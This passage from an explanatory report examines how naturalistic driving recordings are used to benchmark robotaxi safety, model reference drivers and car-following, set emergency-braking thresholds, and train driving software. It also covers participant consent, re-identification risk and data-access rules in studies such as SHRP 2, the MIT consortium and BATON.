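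Jang also shows how an apparently objective definition of a severe crash can mislead. When any crash that ended in a tow counted as severe, driverless vehicles seemed to have 10.3 times the human share of reversing crashes. But companies often tow a robotaxi because it cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained. Under every definition of a reportable crash, driverless vehicles had smaller shares than human drivers of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path.

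Police reports now supply most benchmarks for serious crashes, but naturalistic recordings remain useful for minor ones, which make up much of what robotaxi companies report. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo says nobody can yet estimate a comparable human rate with much certainty.

### A model of an attentive driver

Crash rates can't measure a vehicle's safety until it has driven millions of miles. Before then, a developer can simulate a dangerous situation and compare the vehicle's response with that of a reference driver, a model of how a competent person would act.

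Waymo's model of a reference driver is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Waymo's researchers fitted the model's response times to recorded conflicts in which the driver was looking at the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how the company uses the model to decide whether its vehicles avoid collisions well enough in situations that other road users cause, so the tests do not cover conflicts that its own vehicles start.

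To measure response time, researchers have to decide when the hazard began. In a laboratory, the clock starts when a light comes on, but on the road a car ahead may brake gently, then harder, and a driver in heavy traffic would expect some braking anyway. An influential scheme published in 2000 set standard driver response times of about 0.7 seconds for expected events, 1.25 for unexpected ones and 1.5 for sudden intrusions, but these values can't be used to identify when a hazard began.

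Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, proposed measuring a driver's response time from the first evidence of a conflict that contradicts what the driver expected. In a slow queue where the driver expects the car ahead to slow, timing would start when that car slows more than the driver had reason to expect, not when its brake light comes on.

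The evidence then builds until the need to act is clear, and the time this takes is the ramp-up time. Waymo's model is a straight line:

$$\text{response time} = a + b \times \text{ramp-up time}.$$

With invented values of $a = 0.5$ seconds and $b = 0.7$, a driver responds in 0.64 seconds to a pedestrian who suddenly runs out (a ramp-up time of 0.2 seconds) and in 1.9 seconds to a car ahead that slows gradually (a ramp-up time of 2 seconds). The driver is equally alert in both cases but has to wait longer for clear evidence in the second. Waymo uses a smaller $a$ for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, so the reference driver responds sooner and the test is stricter.

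The moment chosen as the start of the hazard can decide whether a robotaxi does better or worse than the reference driver model. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when a parked car 35 metres ahead turns its front wheels. Half a second later, the parked car pulls out and blocks the lane. The reference driver responds one second after the hazard begins, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared and stops in about another 16 metres.

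- If the hazard begins when the wheels turn, the car covers 15 metres before braking. It has 20 metres left and stops about 4 metres short.
- If the hazard begins when the parked car enters the lane, the car covers 22.5 metres before braking. It has 12.5 metres left and hits the other car at about 7 metres per second.

A robotaxi that hit the parked car at 5 metres per second would have done worse than the first reference driver and better than the second. The result therefore also depends on who marks the start of the hazard. Even SHRP 2's trained coders were inconsistent about what started a conflict, so different people may well mark different starting points.

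*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) calculates surprise to make the choice less subjective. A program predicts what another road user will probably do next, and the further the actual behaviour is from the prediction, the greater the surprise. This makes the judgement repeatable, but it depends on how closely the program's predictions resemble a person's expectations.

Regulators use reference drivers too. Under UN Regulation No. 157, an automated lane-keeping system must avoid collisions at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". When a vehicle cuts in, this modelled driver notices the danger once the vehicle has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and brakes 0.75 seconds later. The model is easy to apply consistently, but its driver notices every cut-in at the same distance, however abrupt or expected it is. *Active inference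 as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) cites work by researchers who have begun to check whether such approval models match real drivers.

A single response time also works poorly when two vehicles are heading straight at each other. A driver who sees an oncoming car drift across the line may reasonably wait to see whether it returns, because swerving at once could cause a crash. Counting that wait as slowness would make careful drivers look inattentive. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) instead describes the driver's behavior as a sequence of stimulus, wait and response.

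### Simulating the traffic around a vehicle

A simulated robotaxi needs simulated drivers around it, and naturalistic recordings can show whether those drivers behave like people. For example, Zhu and colleagues took 50 stretches of expressway driving from each of 42 drivers in the Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study, 863 minutes in all. In each stretch, the driver followed the same vehicle for more than 15 seconds, less than 120 metres behind it.

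For each driver, the team adjusted the numbers in five car-following models until the simulated gap to the vehicle ahead was as close as possible to the recorded one. A genetic algorithm did this by starting with hundreds of random sets of numbers, keeping the best, and repeatedly combining and altering them. The measure of error was

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum (s_{\text{sim}} - s_{\text{obs}})^2}{\sum s_{\text{obs}}^2}},$$

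where $s_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulated gap and $s_{\text{obs}}$ the recorded one. If the recorded gaps are 20, 25 and 30 metres and the simulated ones are 22, 24 and 27, the error is the square root of 14 / 1925, or 8.5 percent.

Zhu and colleagues fitted each model to 40 of a driver's stretches and tested it on the other ten, repeating this until every stretch had been used for testing. The Intelligent Driver Model had the lowest error, 19 percent in both fitting and testing. The other models' test errors ranged up to 34 percent.

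The Intelligent Driver Model sets acceleration by comparing the driver's speed and gap with the ones the driver wants:

$$a = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\beta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,c}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}\,b}}.$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $s$ the gap, $c$ the closing speed and $v_0$ the desired speed. The desired gap $s^*$ grows with speed and closing speed. The other parameters are the maximum acceleration $a_{\max}$, the comfortable braking rate $b$, the gap at a standstill $s_0$, the desired time headway $T$, and $\beta$, which controls how acceleration decreases near the desired speed.

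With the average values from Shanghai, a driver 25 metres behind another car, with both travelling at 20 metres per second, would accelerate slightly, at 0.13 metres per second squared. If the gap were closing at 2 metres per second, the driver's desired gap would rise from 19 to 43 metres and the driver would brake at 1.9 metres per second squared.

None of the recorded stretches contains a collision, but some of the rival models produced collisions in the tests. The full velocity difference model produced 50, the Gazis-Herman-Rothery model 40 and the Wiedemann 99 model four, while the Intelligent Driver Model and the Gipps model produced none. If a developer used one of the crash-prone models for the car behind a simulated robotaxi, some of the rear-end crashes would result from faults in the model. A model that never crashes would instead miss the rear-end crashes that inattentive people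 cause.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, the Gazis-Herman-Rothery law did about as well as the Intelligent Driver Model, but the test lasted only five seconds. The Shanghai stretches were several times longer, so errors had more time to build up.

When Zhu and colleagues fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to one driver and used it to simulate another, the average error rose from 19 to 31 percent, and five crashes appeared in the simulations. They recommend filling a simulation with different types of driver rather than copies of an average one.

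The fitted numbers can also mislead engineers who use them to control a real car. The average desired headway from fitting was 0.88 seconds, but the average headway measured directly from the recordings was 1.80 seconds. The fitted value is just the one that makes the whole formula match the recorded driving. A cruise-control system that used it as its target would follow at about half the distance that people kept.

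### When should a safety system step in?

Automatic emergency braking usually waits until a crash is close. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System*, used Chinese recordings to design a system that takes over control gradually as danger rises. They drew on three sources because each had a different weakness:

- **China-FOT** recorded 32 people who each drove a Volvo for about three months, 129,935 km in total. It covered everyday driving, but its cameras measured distances imprecisely.
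- **A collection of dangerous events** came from recorders that saved 20 seconds of data whenever a car braked at 0.4 g. After filtering and manual checks, the team had 500 cases, of which 75 were dangerous car-following.
- **A carmaker's field test** had more precise sensors, but only 1,220 km of data. It supplied 822 cases of normal following.

Liu and colleagues combined time to collision with a measure they call the time margin. It is the time a driver would have left to start braking if the vehicle ahead suddenly braked hard:

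$$\text{time margin} = \frac{D + \dfrac{v_t^2}{2a} - \dfrac{v_h^2}{2a}}{v_h},$$

where $D$ is the gap, $v_t$ the speed of the vehicle ahead, $v_h$ the driver's own speed, and $a$ the braking rate of both vehicles, set at 7 metres per second squared.

Time to collision alone is not enough to judge danger. For example, one car travels at 31 metres per second behind a car travelling at 30, and another travels at 6 behind a car travelling at 5. If both gaps are 10 metres, the time to collision is 10 seconds in each case. But the time margin is about 0.18 seconds for the fast pair and 1.5 seconds for the slow pair, so only the following driver in the fast pair is in serious danger if the car ahead brakes.

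In the 75 dangerous cases, 5 percent of drivers had started braking by the time the margin fell to 1.4 seconds, half by 0.5 seconds and 95 percent by zero. Liu and colleagues used these values as thresholds for increasing levels of risk. They set similar, speed-dependent thresholds for time to collision, but above about 37 km/h they replaced the values from the recordings with minimum values from earlier work.

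In two of the cases, the time margin reached the first threshold more than ten seconds before the driver braked, because the driver was following too closely. A system that monitored only time to collision would have missed this warning sign.

The combined method separated dangerous from normal driving better than time to collision alone. However, the test used the same 75 dangerous cases that had supplied the thresholds, so the result may be too favourable. Those cases also include only drivers who braked hard, because someone who noticed the problem early and eased off the accelerator would not have triggered the recorder. The thresholds therefore describe late braking rather than good driving. The team tested the gradual transfer of control only in simulation.

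### Training data for perception and driving

Some developers use recordings to train software. In 2020, MIT and Toyota released DriveSeg, a set of road videos in which every pixel has one of 12 labels, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. People labelled 5,000 frames by hand, and a partly automatic method labelled another 20,100 frames from MIT's naturalistic recordings. Researchers can use DriveSeg to train software that identifies the parts of a road scene as it changes over time. MIT's team has also used its face videos to train the networks that estimate where drivers are looking.

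Newer open datasets also include CAN signals. Their creators have used them to train the programs described earlier, which predict changes of control from BATON data and reconstruct routes from CANTraj data.

CAN signals can also supply the training labels for imitation learning, in which a network learns to drive by copying people. Each moment of a recording pairs the camera image with what the driver did next, and training adjusts the network until its steering and braking match the driver's. People rarely let a car drift far out of its lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A small steering error can then take the car into a situation that the recordings don't cover.

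Another difficulty is that software, rather than a person, may be controlling the car in a recording. Automated steering was on for 48 percent of the time in BATON's test set. A network trained on all of BATON would learn partly from people and partly from openpilot. Developers who want to copy human driving have to remove the automated stretches first, which they can do only if the CAN data show when the system was on.

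Ordinary recordings also contain very few crashes. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) describes a way to add crash data without simulation. When a vehicle meets a new situation, a program searches a library of ordinary driving and written NHTSA crash reports for the most similar case. It gives that case to a vision-language model, which judges whether the vehicle is in danger. The crash reports made the model less likely to be overcautious.

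### Is the average driver the wrong standard?

Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (July 2026) covered the results of Teoh and colleagues. The headline refers to the main objection to human benchmarks, which is that the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, so a vehicle can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose drivers are impaired or inattentive for 5 percent of miles and crash ten times as often in those miles. If attentive drivers have one crash per million miles, the average across all driving is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 crashes per million miles. An automated vehicle that crashes 20 percent less than average then has 1.16 crashes per million miles, which is 16 percent more than an attentive driver.

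A 68 percent reduction is much harder to attribute to impaired and inattentive people raising the human average. They would have to raise it to about three times the crash rate of attentive drivers. In SHRP 2 crashes with no known police report, Blanco and colleagues saw a distracted driver in about 32 percent of the more serious crashes and 38 percent of the minor ones. Even if all the distracted drivers' crashes disappeared, the rate would fall by much less than 68 percent. Removing crashes caused by alcohol and fatigue would close some of the remaining gap. Waymo's vehicles probably still crash less often than attentive people, but these figures do not prove it.

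Waymo acknowledges that it has no crash rate for attentive, sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Naturalistic studies could help researchers estimate this mileage, since coders already judge distraction and impairment in baseline samples of driving. Researchers could estimate what share of the time drivers were attentive and sober, then divide the crashes from those periods by the matching mileage. They would need a much larger number of serious crashes than SHRP 2 recorded, on roads like those that robotaxis use.

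Comparing a robotaxi with the average driver is still useful, because the trips it replaces were not all driven by careful people. If it crashes less often than the drivers it replaces, crashes fall, even if an ideal driver would do better. But it would prevent fewer crashes than the comparison suggests if it mostly replaced professional drivers or added trips that nobody would otherwise have made.

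Waymo also keeps this comparison separate from its decision to release software, which it bases on a wider set of tests. Kusano and colleagues say that a crash rate lower than that of the general driving population does not by itself show that a vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.

Simulated traffic should include realistic numbers of people who follow too closely or look up late, not just average drivers, because a robotaxi has to cope with them. The robotaxi does not have to drive like them, so developers using imitation learning can leave out speeding and close following, or add examples of what to avoid. To make these choices, they need a standard from outside the recordings, because a common habit may still be dangerous.

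An attentive reference driver sets a higher standard than an average driver, but still only a human one. A robotaxi's sensors can watch every direction at once, so it might avoid a crash that even an attentive driver could not. Response-time models also cover only the moments before an impact, so they can't be used to test whether a vehicle responds correctly afterward. In one case that Teoh and colleagues describe, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit the pedestrian and then dragged them, probably causing further injury.

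## Who may use the recordings, and what do the people recorded agree to?

SHRP 2 participants let researchers film their faces and log their journeys for months or years, and the researchers promised to keep their identities confidential. But the study's planners also wanted other researchers to use the data for decades. According to the National Academies' *Human Subjects Protections*, the consent forms acknowledged from the start that these aims conflict.

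### Why deleting names is not enough

The Transportation Research Board's *How do I get access to the Safety Data?* lists the data that most often identify a participant: video of the driver's face, GPS traces of whole trips, and unaltered road video of a crash. A GPS trace shows where someone lives and works. Crash video may match a local news report that names the driver.

Deleting these items leaves other clues. The CANTraj tests showed that a program can often recover a route from speed and steering if it knows where the trip began. Driving style can also identify the driver. *Automatic Driver Identification from In-Vehicle Network Logs* (2019) identified which of 33 people was driving with 85 percent accuracy from two minutes of CAN data in urban areas, compared with 3 percent for guessing. The method did not require anyone to work out by hand what the messages meant, so a carmaker's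 secrecy about its DBC files gives drivers little protection.

To identify a driver from CAN logs, someone would need earlier recordings of the same person, which an employer or insurer might have. The researchers argue that CAN logs are therefore personal data under European Union law, and say it is still unclear whether anyone can anonymise them effectively.

The recordings may also be evidence of offences, since a camera can film a participant texting while the log records the speed. For SHRP 2, the US government issued a certificate that lets researchers refuse to identify participants in any civil or criminal proceeding. The National Academies' *Certificate of Confidentiality Applicable to All Study Centers* gives the text and exceptions, including a participant's written consent and certain government audits. The certificate expired in 2013, but people who took part before then keep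 its protection permanently. It covers only the research records, so police could still seek a driver's phone records or data from the car's crash recorder.

### What drivers and passengers agree to

An ethics committee called an institutional review board must approve the plan and the consent form before a US university can recruit people for a study like this. In the MIT study, both primary and secondary drivers must sign a consent form. The primary driver is usually the car's owner or the person who drives it most. In the long-term part of the study, this person also agrees to the installation, the maintenance visits and the warning labels on the windows, and MIT pays them for their time.

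A passenger who sees the labels can decline the lift, but a notice is weaker than consent, and someone who depends on the car may have little choice. The cameras that Fridman and colleagues chose also have microphones, so the recordings may include passengers' conversations.

In SHRP 2, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute gave secondary drivers in Indiana an 11-page form with three choices. They could join the study, stop driving the car while it was in the study, or keep driving without joining. If they kept driving without joining, the recorder would still film them, and staff would delete the data once they had identified the driver.

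Hankey and colleagues report that staff could not match the driver to a consent form in 684,733 trip files, or 10.6 percent of those checked. Only nine of the 3,358 vehicles had no such files, and one had 4,927. Staff deleted another 39,936 files because the driver had signed up after the trip, which mostly happened with secondary drivers.

Staff had to look at these trips before deleting them, so strangers saw images of people who had not agreed to take part. McClafferty and colleagues built a tool that made the review about 25 times faster, but even at five seconds a file, 6.48 million files would take 9,000 hours. The recorder could hold several months of trips, so the review may have happened long after the trip. According to the National Academies, advisers to the study asked for a consistent policy on drivers who had not consented, and for a shorter consent form with an information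 sheet and a brief video.

The participants also agreed to future uses that nobody could describe at the time. The ethics boards allowed researchers to keep identifying data for up to 30 years after the last participant left, or until about 2043. Software can now analyse faces in ways that few participants could have expected in 2010. Any follow-on study needs new ethics approval, with protections at least as strong as the original ones.

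### How SHRP 2 controls access

The SHRP 2 website has three levels of user: guests, registered users and qualified researchers. A Canadian sister study uses the same levels, and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *About User Access Levels* explains what each can see there. A researcher also needs one of several data use licences to take data away.

| Access | What the person must do | What they can use |
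|---|---|---|
| Guest | Nothing | Project documents and summary graphs |
| Registered user | Open an account and accept the terms | User forums, and the application to become a qualified researcher |
| Qualified researcher | Pass about an hour of training on research with human subjects | Detailed records, with road video and sensor curves for individual events |
| Export licence | Get ethics approval and submit a data security plan | Copies of data that do not identify anyone |
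| Enclave licence | The same, and visit a secure room at Virginia Tech | Faces and GPS traces, which cannot leave the room |
| Algorithm licence | The same, without the visit | Results from a program that runs inside the database |

Exporting data already on the website costs little or nothing, but researchers pay for staff time on custom extracts and for using the secure room. They usually have to return or destroy original data two years after their project ends.

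A couple of registered users tried to copy data that the website only let them view. According to the Transportation Research Board's *SHRP 2 Safety Data Update Number 10*, the operators then added a moving watermark to the road video and replaced the sensor curves with approximations. Any research based on copied curves is therefore invalid.

By April 2016, outside users had 121 active or completed licences for the database, which contains faces and home addresses. The Transportation Research Board reports that US universities and their partners held 72 percent of licences and carmakers and their partners 5 percent.

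### Can BATON's video features identify anyone?

BATON is much more open. Anyone can download the car signals, the labels and the features (numbers computed from the video), which are enough to reproduce every result in the paper. Researchers who want the original cabin video have to confirm their identity and pass strict screening. Wang and colleagues will also process the raw video for a researcher and send back the output, an arrangement similar to SHRP 2's algorithm licence.

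Most contributors had already shared their recordings publicly on comma's platform, but the team also asked each of them for permission to use the data in research. The team blurs every face in the cabin except the driver's. Wang and colleagues describe the work as a secondary use of existing data, and their account of consent mentions no ethics-board approval. Contributors can withdraw at any time, and the team then removes their routes from every part of the release, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

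The release includes 43 complete sample routes, with video, that anyone can download. Wang and colleagues' summary does not specify whether the video shows the cabin. If it does, these routes are an exception to their rule that raw video of drivers requires screening.

The features come from V-JEPA 2, a network that reduces each two-second clip to 1,024 or 1,408 numbers. Wang and colleagues call the cabin features "non-invertible", meaning that they can't be turned back into a picture. For faces this is probably true in practice, but the claim is stronger than the evidence supports. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a second network trained to turn the encoder's features back into images produced pictures in which the main parts of the scene were recognisable. That network worked frame by frame, whereas BATON condenses two seconds into one list of numbers, which should lose much more information. In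 *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), pictures generated from a related encoder's features, averaged over a whole image, lacked fine detail.

Features from face-recognition software carry a far greater risk. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) rebuilt faces from such features well enough to fool other face-recognition systems. Engineers train face-recognition systems to keep whatever distinguishes one face from another, but V-JEPA 2 has a different purpose.

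But a driver could be identified without a picture, because anyone with a video of that driver could compute its features and look for a match in BATON. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tested four other general-purpose encoders on photographs of faces, using a threshold that would wrongly match about one in 10,000 pairs of different people. The features revealed little about identity, although those from CLIP revealed more than the rest. The team also tried and failed to reconstruct faces from the features, but warned that this does not prove the features are private.

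These results are only partly reassuring for BATON, even if V-JEPA 2 behaves like the encoders George and colleagues tested. The public features cover only 150 drivers, so someone trying to identify a driver could use a much looser matching threshold. Even if that threshold wrongly matched one pair in 100, comparing one known person with all 150 drivers would produce only about 1.5 false matches. George and colleagues also found that the features depended more on the background than on the face. In BATON, the background is usually the driver's own car, which looks much the same in every clip.

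The easiest way to identify a BATON driver is probably to match the speed curve in the BATON file to the original recording on comma's platform, which doesn't require the video. The original may include the GPS track that Wang and colleagues removed. BATON's rules forbid attempts to identify drivers, but the team cannot easily detect such attempts. For most contributors the added risk is small, because they had already made their original recordings public.

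### Who can check the results?

Full members of the MIT consortium may use the study's data for internal or proprietary purposes. Fridman and colleagues describe no such right for outside researchers, although MIT has released some material, such as the DriveSeg videos. According to MIT's *Celebrating an academic-industry collaboration to advance vehicle technology* (2025), the consortium collected hundreds of terabytes of data in ten years and published selected results.

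The most important claims about partial automation are the hardest for outsiders to check. To test whether drivers looked away more often, a critic would have to recode the face video, the most restricted part of any collection. The two conflicting analyses of crashes and near-crashes in the loaned cars both came from Virginia Tech. To correct its Volvo results, IIHS had to recode footage that readers of the original paper could not see. BATON's openness only partly solves this problem, because researchers can rerun the programs on the features but cannot judge for themselves where a driver was looking.

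Companies also pay for research on their own products. Toyota is a founding member of the MIT consortium, and a manager at its safety research centre told MIT that the work had helped Toyota study how people use technologies now on sale. Google commissioned the comparison of its test cars with human drivers. Funding doesn't necessarily bias a result, and the apparent mistake in that comparison's crash rates was unfavourable to Google. Readers could spot the mistake because the study's inputs were public, but they can't check which consortium analyses remained unpublished, or why.

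The argument for the consortium is that the data might not exist without it. Instrumenting cars and storing billions of video frames is expensive, and rival companies that share the cost can all learn from the same recordings. Fridman and colleagues argue that competitors gain more by collaborating when the way forward is uncertain. The consortium also gets findings to engineers who can act on them. Toyota applied MIT's research on how drivers and pedestrians communicate through movement to its automated shuttles at the Tokyo Olympics, and an international standard now includes the idea as a best practice. MIT researchers have also published unflattering results about drivers using Tesla and Volvo systems.

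These are good reasons to give companies access, but they do less to justify excluding others. The strongest argument for exclusivity is that companies might stop paying if everyone could have the data for free. The consortium could address this by giving members the recordings first and letting outside researchers apply for SHRP 2-style licences a few years later. It could also publish a list of the analyses it has started, so readers would know when a result was missing.

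### What carmakers record, and what regulators can obtain

Carmakers can collect far more data than any of these studies. In ten months, the Super Cruise fleet covered more than five times as many miles with the system on as MIT's cars drove in total in the first 37 months of its study. Tesla says its customers have driven billions of miles with Full Self-Driving, and one billion miles is about 20 times the total driven in SHRP 2. These records are mostly logs and short clips rather than continuous video. Companies publish little beyond summary figures, such as miles per crash, which outsiders cannot check.

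The consent is also weaker. An owner typically accepts a privacy policy when setting up the car, and no ethics board has to approve it. Other people who drive the car may never see the policy. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting and selling data on drivers' precise locations and driving behaviour without properly informing them. General Motors agreed to a settlement that barred it from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

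As of 2026, US authorities can learn a lot about a particular crash but have no routine access to carmakers' recordings of ordinary driving. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep parts of their required crash reports confidential, including the description of what happened. During a defect investigation, NHTSA can order a company to hand over records. The NTSB, which investigates crashes but does not regulate carmakers, obtained the driver-monitoring system's output for both BlueCruise crashes but could only estimate how long the San Antonio driver had looked away.

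In Europe, UN Regulation No. 171 requires carmakers to monitor the Level 2 systems approved under it and report safety-critical events to the authority that approved the systems. Outside researchers cannot count on seeing these reports.

Regulators could get comparison data without collecting images of anyone's face by using the idea behind SHRP 2's algorithm licence. A regulator would send the carmaker a program that counts, for example, long glances away from the road per hour with the automation on and off, on the same kinds of road. The company would run it on its own records and return only the totals. The regulator would still need a way to confirm that the program had processed every trip, not a favourable selection.
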